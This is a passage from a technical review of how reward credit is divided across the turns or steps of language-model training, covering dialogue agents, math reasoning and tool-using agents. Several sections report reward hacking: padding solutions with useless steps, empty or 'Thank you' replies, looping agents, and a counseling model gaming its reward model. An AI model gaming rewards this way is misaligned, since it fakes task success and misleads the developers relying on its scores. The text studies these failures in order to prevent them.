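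The squared error of the total fell to about 25 for both versions, which is an error of about 5 points. This drop is hard to interpret because the paper repeats the older methods' errors from the 2024 study, which tested on 50 conversations, while the new study tested on 40. The result is also surprisingly good. According to the paper's formula, the error measures the smaller reward model, which receives neither the rating nor the listener's behavior. That model would have to predict from text alone, to within about 5 points, how much somebody enjoyed a half-hour call. If the figure instead describes o3-mini's own scores, it shows little more than that those scores add up to the rating o3-mini was given.

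The better fit did not produce clearly better replies. On CANDOR, the text-only agent scored 23.7% for connection and the agent with behavior scored 25%. GELI scored 27%, although its squared error was seven times larger. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* still presents this as a success because its method doesn't need GELI's hand-designed rule for interpreting faces.

Results on the other two collections were mixed. On SODA, the text-only agent did worse than the untrained model on connection, interest, and whether workers wanted to talk to it or use it again. The behavior version beat the untrained model on all of these. On ESConv, the share of replies that made workers want to use the agent again rose from 17% to 40% with the behavior version, but the share they judged sensible fell from 92% to 77%.

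Both GELI studies ran each training procedure only once, so their margins of error reflect variation between sets of excerpts, not how much the agent would change if it were trained again. Without repeated runs, the gap between GELI and LLM-GELI is too small to mean much. The gap left by RRD's failure on CANDOR is much larger and appeared in both studies.

### Credit without a fixed total

In *SOTOPIA-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) deliberately drop the requirement that credits add up. Their agents play scenarios from SOTOPIA, a role-playing environment in which two characters have private goals, such as getting a friend to share the only blanket on a cold camping trip. GPT-4o grades each conversation from 0 to 10 for how well a character achieved its goal. It also grades other qualities, including the characters' relationship and what they learned.

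After a conversation ends, GPT-4o reads all of it and judges how important each utterance was. Yu and colleagues convert this to a number $a_t$ between 0 and 1 and multiply it by the grade G:

$$c_t = G\,a_t$$

Several utterances can each receive the full grade, so the credits can sum to much more than G. Yu and colleagues calculate such credits for the goal, the relationship and knowledge, rescale each kind to between 0 and 1, and average the three. They train a reward model on the results, then use GRPO to improve one utterance at a time, so this is also own-share training.

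Yu and colleagues tried three other ways of dividing the goal grade. "Singular" gives the whole grade to the most important utterance. "Scaled" divides each $a_t$ by their sum, so the credits add up to G. "Uniform" gives every utterance the same credit, but the paper describes the amount inconsistently, as the full G in the main text and as an equal share of G in the appendix. The table shows goal grades on SOTOPIA's 14 hard scenarios. Before reinforcement learning, an agent trained to imitate GPT-4o's conversations scored 6.76.

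| Division of the goal grade | Adds up to G? | After training | Choosing among samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Unclear | 5.61 | 6.79 |
| Singular | Yes | 6.64 | 7.07 |
| Scaled | Yes | 6.74 | 7.20 |
| Direct ($G\,a_t$) | No | 7.21 | 6.97 |

Only the agents trained on turn scores that didn't have to add up to a fixed total did better than imitation. Yu and colleagues say this is because fewer constraints give the language model more freedom to assign scores. That explanation doesn't fit the scaled version, which they describe as rescaling scores that GPT-4o had already assigned freely.

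Own-share training offers a better explanation. Suppose one conversation earns a grade of 8 through four equally decisive utterances, and another earns 4 through a single one. Direct credit gives each decisive utterance its conversation's full grade, 8 in the first and 4 in the second. Scaled credit divides the grade among the decisive utterances, giving 2 and 4, so training favors the utterance from the worse conversation. Scaled credit also depends on how many important utterances will follow, which the reward model has no information about.

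The last column of the table shows the opposite result, with scaled credit best and direct credit third. For this test, Yu and colleagues left the imitating agent unchanged, had it write several candidates for each utterance, and used the reward model to pick the best. The 0.23 gap between scaled and direct credit is small, since the paper gives the same final agent a score of 7.17 in one table and 7.39 in another for what appears to be the same test. But the reversal makes it harder to conclude that direct credit is simply more accurate.

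If Yu and colleagues rescaled the credits to run from 0 to 1 within each conversation, scaled and direct credit would become identical, because the two differ only by a constant factor within a conversation. The comparison makes sense only if they rescaled across the whole dataset or didn't rescale at all, and the formula doesn't make clear how, or whether, they rescaled.

#### What else changed the score

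Combining goal, relationship and knowledge credit raised the score from 7.21 to 7.81. Giving one of the three twice the weight of the others lowered it to between 7.05 and 7.41, and adding credit for believability lowered it to 6.30. These changes are at least about as large as the change from scaled to direct credit. Training on relationship credit alone gave a goal grade of 7.24, slightly higher than training on goal credit alone, so assigning the right amount of goal credit to each utterance may matter less than it seems.

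The trained agent scored much lower, at only 6.69, when GPT-4o had to judge each utterance without knowing what came next. This supports the idea that an utterance's value depends on what follows it, but it doesn't show that the values should add up to any particular total.

Part of the improvement may come from learning what GPT-4o scores highly, since GPT-4o supplied the training labels as well as the grades. Yu and colleagues tested this by using other models as graders and conversation partners, and the combined version still scored higher than the version with goal credit alone. Human graders, who read 28 conversations per method, gave both versions lower scores and found a smaller difference between them. They gave the combined version 5.89 and the goal-only version 5.80, whereas GPT-4o gave them 7.81 and 7.21.

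### Shapley values that stop adding up

Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) object in *SAVOIR* that GPT-4o's judgments in SOTOPIA-RL lack theoretical grounding and are based only on what happened, even though an early remark can create an opportunity that the speaker then misses. They replace the judgments with Shapley values calculated from simulated conversations.

For each set S of the agent's utterances, SAVOIR reconstructs a history that contains only those utterances and the partner's original replies to them. Two language models then continue the conversation to its end. The coalition value v(S) is the average grade over two such continuations, where each grade weights the goal at 0.5, the relationship at 0.3 and knowledge at 0.2. The reconstructed histories have the usual weaknesses of deleting turns, since a later reply may refer to a missing offer, or the agent may make the offer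 again.

SAVOIR samples up to 12n + 2 sets for n utterances, with a maximum of 200. It then estimates the Shapley values by weighted least squares. A conversation with eight utterances needs 98 sets and 196 simulated continuations. (Feng and colleagues give these figures for 16 utterances, but their formula gives 194 sets in that case.)

With only two continuations per set, the estimated credits are noisy. If grades typically vary by 1.5 points between continuations (an invented but plausible figure), each credit has a standard error of about 0.2, even with a well-balanced sample of 98 sets.

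#### A worked example

In an example from Feng and colleagues, Mia wants to finish a level of her video game, and Benjamin wants help with a speech. Mia first explains that she needs to win. She then promises to help afterwards, improves the offer by promising to finish in five minutes and write a detailed outline, and closes the deal. The expected grade is 5.0 with none of these four utterances and 8.0 with all of them.

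| Mia's utterance | Shapley value | Credit after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| States what she wants | 0.4 | 0.83 |
| First offer | 0.8 | 4.17 |
| Improved offer | 1.5 | 10 |
| Closes the deal | 0.3 | 0 |
| Sum | 3.0 | 15 |

The Shapley values sum to 3.0, the difference between 8.0 and 5.0. The two offers behave partly like substitutes. The first alone raises the grade by 1.8 and the second alone by 2.5. These gains add up to 4.3, more than the 3.0 to be divided.

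SAVOIR then rescales the values within the conversation so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 10. The rescaled credits sum to 15, which is unrelated to the outcome, and a failed conversation could get the same credits. The reward model learns from these credits, so it is never trained on credits that add up to the outcome.

Feng and colleagues present the Shapley axioms as a guarantee of fair credit, but only symmetry still holds after the rescaling. Efficiency fails. An utterance that never changes anything can get positive credit if another one did harm, and the credits for two scores no longer add up to the credit for their sum. The rescaling preserves only the order of the utterances within a conversation and the relative gaps between them. In this example even the order is uncertain, because the gap of 0.1 between Mia's first and last utterances is smaller than the plausible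 error.

#### Scores and a disputed baseline

SAVOIR's main result is a goal grade of 7.18 on the hard scenarios with GPT-4o as the partner, against 6.68 for SOTOPIA-RL. Feng and colleagues state that they reproduced SOTOPIA-RL's results with its official code and the same limits on computing power. Yu and colleagues report 7.17 for SOTOPIA-RL on the same test, which would reduce SAVOIR's improvement to 0.01. The next table compares all four settings.

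| Scenarios and partner | SAVOIR | SOTOPIA-RL, as SAVOIR reports it | SOTOPIA-RL, in its own paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, GPT-4o | 7.18 | 6.68 | 7.17 |
| All, GPT-4o | 8.42 | 8.31 | 8.31 |
| Hard, self-play | 7.93 | 7.81 | 7.81 (imitating partner) |
| All, self-play | 8.43 | 7.80 | 8.57 (imitating partner) |

An honest reproduction can score lower than the original, especially on less hardware. But two of the other three entries match the SOTOPIA-RL paper to the last digit, even though one of them comes from conversations with an imitating partner instead of self-play. The 7.80 matches that paper's score for the imitating agent before any reinforcement learning. SAVOIR may still be better, but these comparisons don't show by how much. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the partner, its reported lead is only 0.10 (6.64 against 6.54).

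Feng and colleagues also tested the parts of their method separately, with GPT-4o as the partner. Using each utterance's value by itself, v({t}), gave 6.89, compared with 7.18 for the full method. Both versions use simulated continuations, so the difference suggests that considering an utterance in several contexts may help. But 0.29 is not much larger than the variation between the scores that Yu and colleagues report for the same agent. The comparison also doesn't test the fixed total, which the rescaling has already removed.

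A third version, which they call "Shapley-only", scored 6.96. It uses the final grade of the complete conversation as v(S), without simulating anything. Taken literally, this can't work. If v(S) is the same for every set, adding an utterance never changes it, so every Shapley value is zero. If the empty set is an exception with a value of zero, all the utterances get equal shares. In both cases the credits are equal, so rescaling them to run from 0 to 10 would mean dividing by zero. The researchers must have done something else, and without knowing what, nobody can use the 6.96 as evidence for the Shapley value.

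In the human evaluation, five experts compared the two systems on the 14 hard scenarios. They gave SAVOIR's replies 4.06 out of 5 for strategy and SOTOPIA-RL's 3.41. They found SAVOIR's credit fairer in 67% of comparisons and SOTOPIA-RL's fairer in 16%, with moderate agreement between experts. These results support SAVOIR's ranking of utterances more directly than the disputed scores do. The experts judged whether useful utterances got more credit than useless ones, which again doesn't depend on what the credits add up to.

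### Comparisons that come close to testing the sum

None of these studies isolates the effect of requiring credits to add up. A clean test would compare two versions of the same credits, one of them adjusted to sum to the outcome, with the same average credit size in both. It would also use a learner that counts later rewards, because the theory's guarantees don't cover own-share training, and it would repeat the training several times. SOTOPIA-RL compares scaled and direct credit based on the same judgments, but it doesn't meet the other conditions.

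Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, make a similar comparison with a learner that does count later rewards. They trained a small model on mathematics tutoring, document writing and medical consultations, with another language model playing the user. Their reward model is also a language model, and a turn's reward $r_k$ depends on how much more probable the turn's words are under this model than under a fixed copy of it from before training. They train the reward model so that the sum of these rewards predicts the outcome, but the sum does not have to equal it.

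In a second version, they force the credits to add up to the outcome R:

$$c_k = R\,\frac{e^{r_k/\eta}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\eta}}$$

The setting η determines how unequal the shares are. A very small η gives the whole session score to one turn, and a very large one gives every turn the same share.

The version with the fixed total did better in eight of nine combinations of task and learning method. With PPO, which uses a second network to estimate later rewards, it scored higher on all three tasks, including medical consultations (59.4 to 54.9). The other two learning methods compare a turn's reward only with the rewards of the corresponding turn in other attempts, so they amount to own-share training. With those methods, the fixed total did better in five of six comparisons. The exception was document writing with GRPO, where it scored 37.9 and the other version scored 39.9.

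This is the best evidence from dialogue for a fixed total, but the formula also changes other things. Credits can no longer be negative, so a turn that does harm gets a small positive share, and every turn of a conversation with an outcome of 0 gets 0. The formula also stabilizes the size of the rewards. Without it, the relation between the summed rewards and the outcome kept drifting during training, and Wang and colleagues think that removing this drift explains much of the benefit. A method could stabilize the rewards without fixing their total, but they did not test one.

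They also compared dividing each outcome into random shares that summed to it with giving every turn the whole outcome. The random shares did worse in five of six cases, which suggests that making credit add up is not enough by itself.

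## Does a fixed total stop a model from collecting reward turn by turn?

Most of the dialogue agents learned to improve one reply at a time, so they had nothing to gain from extra turns. A learner that adds up its scores over a whole run can gain a lot from them. If each turn can earn up to m points, a run of n turns can earn up to n × m, whether or not it achieves anything. A fixed total removes this incentive, since a turn that leaves the outcome unchanged can then gain credit only if other turns lose the same amount. This is the strongest practical argument for efficiency, because agents rewarded for each step have repeatedly learned to take more steps.

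### Agents that went in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point and earned the reward again on every lap.

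A talk on Ng and colleagues' shaping theorem illustrates the problem with a bicycle on a short track. Every move loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and the developer adds 3 for each move in the right direction. A move forward then earns 2 points and a move back loses 1. Each round trip earns 1 point, so the bicycle scores highest by going back and forth forever without reaching the goal. If the developer also subtracts 3 for each move back, as potential-based shaping requires, the added points cancel out over a round trip, which then loses 2 points.

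OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a better-known case. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players score points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored 20% more than human players on average.

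DeepMind (2020) treats the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy, which is fair if the real goal is to finish the race. But the agent was maximizing the game's score, and those points add up to that score, so they were an efficient division of it. A fixed total would have helped only if it had depended on the boat's finishing position.

### Needless steps in mathematics

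Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, found similar behavior in language models that solve mathematics problems. They used a process reward model, which scores the individual steps of a solution. If $p_k$ is the score of step k, which is at most 1, and C is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, a solution of K steps earned

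$$5C + p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_K$$

Training also penalized the model for drifting too far from the original model. To label steps for the process reward model, Gao and colleagues had a language model finish each partial solution eight times. They counted the latest step as correct if at least one attempt reached the right answer. A pointless step can easily pass this test because it doesn't stop the language model from reaching the right answer.

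The model learned to write many such steps. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.97. Much later it was still writing steps that were just an emoji (0.20) or the word "nothing" (0.13). The response earned 146 points, and a correct answer could have supplied only 5 of them.

Gao and colleagues tried two remedies. Clip replaces each step's score with

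$$\min(p_k - \eta,\; 0)$$

where η is a threshold that the developer chooses. Steps that reach the threshold earn nothing and weaker steps lose points, so padding can never pay.

Delta pays the difference between neighboring scores. Step k earns $p_k - p_{k+1}$, except that the second-to-last step earns its full score $p_{K-1}$ and the last step earns only the reward for a correct answer. Adding up the process rewards from step k onwards gives

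$$(p_k - p_{k+1}) + (p_{k+1} - p_{k+2}) + \dots + (p_{K-2} - p_{K-1}) + p_{K-1} = p_k$$

The scores after $p_k$ cancel, as the potentials do in reward shaping, so the whole solution earns $p_1 + 5C$. This total can't exceed 6, no matter how many steps the model writes.

Unusually, Delta subtracts the next step's score instead of the previous one's. A high score at step k raises the return counted from step k, but lowers the reward of step k - 1 by the same amount. Each step is credited only with rewards from that step onwards, so the reduction at step k - 1 doesn't count against step k. The total depends only on the first step's score, yet every step is still trained on its own score. Delta therefore stops padding from accumulating reward, but training can still favor a kind of step that scores well by itself.

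The table shows how often Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, solved problems from the MATH benchmark after training with each reward.

| Reward used in training | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 24.9 |
| Correct answer only | 30.6 |
| Correct answer and summed step scores | 11.2 |
| Correct answer and Clip | 30.3 |
| Correct answer and Delta | 30.7 |
| Correct answer, Clip and Delta | 31.4 |

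The 11.2% came after one pass through the training problems, and performance kept getting worse. Clip and Delta together prevented this decline but added little improvement. For five of the six models that Gao and colleagues trained, the combination beat training on correct answers alone on this test, each time by less than one percentage point.

### Crediting the worst step

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) attributes the problem to adding up step scores. It includes a nine-step solution whose first three steps only plan. The process reward model scored the steps 0.97, 0.75, 0.99, 0.90, -0.53, 0.70, -0.70, -0.22 and -0.32. If each step gets the sum of all scores from that step onwards, the three planning steps get 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and all six solution steps get negative credit. A model trained on such sums learned to write "thinking" steps and never solve the problem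 it was given.

Their method, PURE, judges a solution by its worst step. It first transforms the scores $r_1, \dots, r_n$ into

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

The fraction is a weight, and the weights sum to 1. Lower scores get larger weights, and a smaller T widens the gap. As T approaches zero, the worst step keeps its full score and every other step gets 0. The worst step and every step before it then have a return equal to the lowest score, while the steps after it have a return of 0.

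Despite the paper's title, PURE still sums rewards across steps, but it transforms them first so that their total approaches the worst step's score as T approaches 0. With T = 0.1, the value used in training, the nine transformed rewards in the example sum to -0.66, close to the lowest score of -0.70. The original scores sum to 2.54.

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which averaged 39.5% on five mathematics benchmarks before training. With summed step scores, training collapsed at training step 25, and the average had fallen to about 30% by training step 80. PURE reached 49.3% using process rewards alone, compared with 48.3% for training on correct answers alone, and it needed about 30% as many training steps as that method to reach the same accuracy. Combining process rewards with known answers for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3%. Almost all of the mixture's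 lead over training on correct answers alone comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where it scored 82.5% against 60%. On the other four, the averages are about 46% and 45%. For a general-purpose model of the same size, the mixture's lead was spread more evenly across the benchmarks.

*Stop Summation* lists three kinds of reward hacking:

- With ordinary sums, the model planned without solving.
- With an unsuitable baseline, it put everything into one enormous step. This baseline subtracted an average step reward once per step, so solutions with more steps lost more.
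- With process rewards alone, even PURE eventually produced replies such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. The process reward model reads from left to right, so it gave these openings high scores without knowing that no solution would follow.

The empty replies appeared at step 270 in the main experiment and eventually in every run that used only process rewards. Adding the known answers prevented them.

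A growing total explains hacking with process rewards better than summation itself does. Cheng and colleagues compared the minimum with a sum that grows with the number of steps. Gao and colleagues' Delta rewards are also summed, but their total is bounded, and they didn't cause a collapse. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) goes further than this evidence when it repeats the diagnosis that summation is a primary cause.

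### What the credits should sum to

A developer who wants to prevent padding can therefore choose among several totals. Suppose a correct solution has three steps that score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, and the model appends ten useless steps. The table shows the totals when the useless steps each score 0.9 and when they each score 0.2, using a threshold of 0.8 for Clip.

| Total | Original | Ten extra steps at 0.9 | Ten extra steps at 0.2 |
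|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 2.2 | 11.2 | 4.2 |
| Average score | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.32 |
| Clip | -0.3 | -0.3 | -6.3 |
| Delta (first step's score) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Lowest score | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Outcome (correct answer) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the plain sum rewards useless steps that the reward model scores poorly. The average is a popular alternative. *rePIRL* (2026) uses it when training a process reward model, explicitly to reduce hacking, and *AdaReasoner* (2026) averages the scores of an agent's tool calls. But useless steps still raise the average if they score above it. In Gao and colleagues' tests on artificial solutions, averaging could still favor a solution that repeated its last sentence often enough.

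Some developers cap the bonus instead. In *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025), an agent earns 0.1 per valid tool call, up to a maximum of 1, plus 1 for success or -1 for failure and up to 0.1 for correct formatting. A failed run gets at most 0.1 in total, so it can't outscore a successful one by making more calls. But an agent that needs only two calls can still gain 0.8 by making eight unnecessary ones. *MUA-RL* (2025) avoids this problem by giving its customer-facing agents no step rewards, only 1 for completing the whole task and 0 otherwise.

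Using the lowest score makes sense for mathematics, where one wrong step usually ruins a proof, but it suits conversations less well. A support agent may suggest the wrong fix for a printer, notice the mistake and then solve the problem. The wrong fix is still the worst turn, so PURE gives the correction almost no credit.

PURE can even give a worse step a higher return. Suppose the lowest score so far is 0.5 and one step remains. In the limit of small T, a final step that scores 0.9 has a return of 0, because the worst step came earlier. A final step that scores 0.3 becomes the worst step and has a return of 0.3. Nägele and colleagues' method, which rewards each step by the change in the minimum score, has the same total but avoids this error, since it gives 0 to the stronger step and -0.2 to the weaker one.

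The outcome is the natural choice when someone can measure it properly. It allows for recovery from a mistake, and it doesn't depend on the number of turns or on where one step ends and the next begins. By contrast, *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) warns that under its own method, a model can split a large step into many small ones to get more of its text rewarded.

### Where a fixed total gives no protection

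Dividing the outcome score exactly across turns won't help if the score is wrong. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents' success on the task the benchmark measured with their success on the real one. The gap grew from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. In mathematics and science, a reward for the correct final answer is the same for a derivation and a lucky guess. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that this is why models learn to guess an answer and then check it. One of Cheng and colleagues' runs, with process rewards doubled, collapsed within five updates after the answer checker began to accept long, repetitive solutions as correct.

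A fixed total is also weak protection if it depends on an estimate the agent can influence. Suppose telescoping credit rewards the support agent for each change in the predicted chance of success. The agent writes "Your printer should work now!" and the prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.8, although nothing about the printer has changed. If the customer later reports whether it works, a final correction removes the extra 0.3 on average. Without that report, the agent keeps the extra credit. Even with the report, own-share training would reward the message, because the correction comes after it.

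Language models used as judges have the same weakness. In an example from *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), an agent that has to show repeated attempts to fix a program can satisfy the judge by running the same test command several times. The remedy, which resembles Clip, is a program that checks for such tricks and gives each step either -1 or 0, so the agent gains nothing by collecting these rewards. Process reward models also score longer reasoning steps higher even when the logic is the same, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), so a model that can't gain reward by adding steps may write longer ones instead.

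The opposite problem arises when the total falls on very few steps. If a solution has only one step, that step gets the whole total, and the process reward model becomes an outcome model. Clip and the lowest score both favor solutions with fewer steps, because an extra step can lower the total but never raise it. Without a reward for finishing the task to counteract this, the safest reply is a very short one, such as PURE's "Thank you".

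### Current agents and conversations

The mathematics experiments used older models with at most 7 billion parameters, but the problem persists with newer ones. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude that process reward models often help to choose among finished solutions but have a less clear advantage in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards can do better. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) still write the standard objective for step rewards as a plain sum. They see length bias and credit assignment errors as symptoms of the same conflict between the measured reward and good reasoning.

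In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) tested a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, on editing film trailers with tools. Every turn got the usual GRPO advantage for the finished edit, plus 0.5 times a process term. This term compared a judge's score for the turn with the scores for the same-numbered turn in other attempts. In another run, they reduced the 0.5 weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 of 50.

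| Training | Task score | Tool calls per run | Runs cut off by a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 61.4 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 52.2 | 0.3% |
| Turn scores at a fixed weight | 0.334 | 165.8 | 44.1% |
| Turn scores that fade out | 0.447 | 99.5 | 6.2% |

With the fixed weight, the agent kept inspecting footage and often never delivered an edit. The judge's scores kept rising while the outcome fell. But this method doesn't add up scores across turns, so a growing sum can't be the whole explanation. An agent trained on the score of its current turn may make another careful inspection instead of finishing, as long as the judge scores inspections well. Dividing the outcome's credit among the turns should remove this incentive if the learner counts later credit, because a run that delivers nothing has no credit to divide. Zhao and colleagues didn't test this, but their fading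 weight has a similar effect by the end of training, when only the outcome counts.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports the same pattern in a model that learns to write critiques. The process reward measured how closely the model's critiques matched human-written ones. Late in training, the model repeated identical critiques, and the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell.

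Extra turns are probably less of a danger in conversation than in mathematics, because customers lose patience and leave, though simulated customers may be more tolerant. The greater difficulty is that another model often has to judge the outcome of a conversation, whereas a program can check a mathematical answer. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) give an example of this difficulty in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a counseling model on conversations with a simulated patient, in which it wrote up to four replies. A reward model based on psychologists' preferences scored each reply, and the conversation's reward was the average.

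The model hacked the reward even though the average is bounded and four replies leave little room for padding. Its scores kept rising while its results on MindEval, a separate test of mental health conversations, first improved and then declined. Many of the patterns, such as stacking several questions together or asking questions that offered two options, also appeared when Baldo and colleagues trained the model on single replies. In that experiment, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%.

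Baldo and colleagues then retrained the reward model with about 15,000 new comparisons that targeted these habits. The counseling model mostly switched to other habits that earned high reward, and its MindEval scores fell again. Updating a set of penalties during training worked better. Every five training steps, another language model read a sample of replies, looked for habits that the reward model seemed to reward, and wrote new penalties for them. With single replies, the final MindEval score was 3.80 with the penalties and 3.37 without them. In the four-reply conversations, the penalties also kept the scores from falling.

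## Do credits that add up train better tool-using agents?

Agents that search the web or operate software often take dozens of turns before anyone can score the result, so dividing the score well among those turns could help them a lot. Some training methods divide an agent's progress so that the shares add up. Others add rewards to the final score, and a few compare actions with one another without dividing anything. Both dividing progress and adding rewards have beaten training on the final score alone. But none of the experiments changed the total credit while keeping everything else the same, so they don't show whether making credits add up helped.

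### Rewarding progress towards a known answer

SPA-RL (2025) trains a second model to estimate how far an agent has progressed in its task, and rewards each step with the increase in that estimate. As in RUDDER, the increases add up to the last estimate minus the first.

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, do without a trained estimator. Their agents answer research questions that have a short, known answer, such as the name of a company. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the original model reads the record so far, and Tao and colleagues measure how probable the correct answer is under that model. Let $\ell_k$ be the average log-probability of the answer's tokens after k tool calls, which is 0 if the model is certain of the answer and negative otherwise. The remaining gap is $d_k = -\ell_k + 0.1$, and the next tool call earns

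$$\delta_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

A call that halves the gap earns log 2, or about 0.69, however large the gap was. A call that finds nothing new earns about 0, and repeating it ten times still earns about 0 in total, because the credits of all T calls sum to $\log(d_0/d_T)$.

Because of the logarithm, two calls with the same absolute gain can receive different credits. In one run, a call raised $\ell$ from -5.12 to -1.57. In another, a call raised it from -10.66 to -7.11. Both gains were about 3.55, but the first call received a credit of 1.18 and the second only 0.41, because the second still left the model far from the answer.

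#### Averaging over later calls

A search often returns only a list of links, and the answer appears when the agent opens one of them. RUDDER's ideal credit would already reward the search, because it measures the outcome to expect from the agent's usual next steps. The frozen model judges only what is in the record, so the search earns little and opening the page earns nearly everything. Tao and colleagues therefore give each call a weighted average of its own credit and the credits of the next two calls:

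$$c_k = \frac{\delta_k + 0.8\,\delta_{k+1} + 0.64\,\delta_{k+2}}{2.44}$$

Near the end of a run, the average covers only the calls that remain. The paper acknowledges that the averaged credits no longer telescope, and its examples show how far off the totals can be. In a question about two Canadian airlines, the first search almost answered it, and the three calls received credits of 6.39, 0.59 and 0.10. In a question about suicide prevention on the railways, the agent opened two unhelpful pages before it found the right one.

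| Run | One-step credits | Sum | Averaged credits | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer found at once | 6.39, 0.59, 0.10 | 7.08 | 2.84, 0.37, 0.10 | 3.31 |
| Answer found late | 1.63, -1.03, -1.04, 6.05 | 5.61 | 0.06, 0.82, 2.11, 6.05 | 9.04 |

After averaging, the agent that found the answer late has almost three times the total credit of the agent that found it immediately. The two unhelpful pages also get positive credit, only because a helpful one followed. Adding up these credits would reward a learner for stalling before its decisive search.

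TRACE doesn't add up the credits when it trains the agent. Each token in a tool call gets the run's usual GRPO advantage plus 0.2 times that call's credit, and the outcome is weighted slightly more for the last three calls. This is own-share training with a two-call lookahead, combined with a signal from the final result.

#### Results on research questions

Tao and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3 on synthetic questions that each required at least two documents. They compared TRACE with GRPO, its variant GSPO, which weights updates by whole responses instead of tokens, and GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same state. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions with a fixed collection of documents, and the average over four benchmarks.

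| Training | BrowseComp-Plus (4B) | Average (4B) | BrowseComp-Plus (30B) | Average (30B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 | 13.4 | 8.4 | 16.7 |
| GRPO | 30.0 | 29.5 | 36.4 | 32.5 |
| GSPO | 29.7 | 28.2 | 39.7 | 33.3 |
| GiGPO | 27.7 | 26.5 | 33.0 | 29.7 |
| TRACE | 35.6 | 34.0 | 42.6 | 38.1 |

TRACE has the best result in every column and improved earlier in training than GRPO. But GRPO trains only on whether the final answer was right, while TRACE also measures how close each failed run came. That extra information alone could explain the gain, whether or not the credits add up.

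The method depends on having a short correct answer to measure. Tao and colleagues doubt that it would work for a software patch spread over many files, or for a user whose preferences aren't fully specified. A support conversation has the same limitation, because nobody can write down in advance the one reply that would solve the problem.

### Finding the answer and then losing it

The telescoping credits are most informative for runs that go wrong late. Tao and colleagues describe five failures in which the record made the correct answer highly probable until a single tool call undid this. All five calls were text searches within a page.

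In one of them, the agent had to count how many of three women shared a surname, and the correct answer was 2. It searched an incomplete page for "Bush", got no matches and answered 0. Its seven calls received credits of 2.31, 0.10, -1.32, 0.09, 0.35, 0.98 and -4.05. In another, the agent had a page that listed workshop fees by city and needed only to compare them with a threshold. It searched the page for "fees greater than", a phrase from the question, found nothing and again answered 0 instead of 2. That search received -3.48. A third search, which received -3.63, found the right name but in a sentence about the wrong wedding.

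GRPO would penalize every call in these runs equally, including those that found the evidence. The one-step credits put most of the blame on one call. TRACE trains on averaged credits, which are less precise. In the surname example, the call just before the fatal search completed the evidence and had a one-step credit of 0.98, but its averaged credit is (0.98 - 0.8 × 4.05)/1.8, or about -1.26.

The text search also may not have been the mistake. Searching a page for a name does no harm if the agent understands that finding no match on an incomplete page proves nothing. The credit fell because the frozen model, too, gave the correct answer a lower probability after reading "No matches". A more careful model might have given the search zero credit and the final answer all the blame. Replacing the frozen model with a copy from 200 steps into training raised the BrowseComp-Plus score only from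 35.6 to 36.1, but the two models probably share most of their weaknesses.

### Comparing actions from the same state

GiGPO finds states that several attempts at the same task passed through, such as the same page of an online shop, and compares the actions that the agent took there, so it doesn't need to divide a score. For the support agent that asks its question half of the time, asking gets 0.2 on average and not asking gets -0.2. These numbers don't have to add up over a conversation, because GiGPO scores each choice separately.

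This is a sound way to compare choices, and it doesn't penalize a turn for sharing its success with many others. But matching states are hard to find. Two agents that phrase their first search differently get different results and may never be in the same state again, so only their opening choices can be compared. This may be why GiGPO did worse than GRPO in Tao and colleagues' experiments, although they didn't test this explanation. Conversations have the same problem because they rarely repeat.

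### Keeping the final score and adding rewards

Zeng and colleagues' turn-level versions of GRPO and PPO add fixed bonuses for useful searches, so an agent can earn 0.7 from its search and still answer wrongly. *AttnSR* (2026) adds rewards more cautiously, by keeping the final score R and making the added rewards for earlier steps depend on whether R was above or below average.

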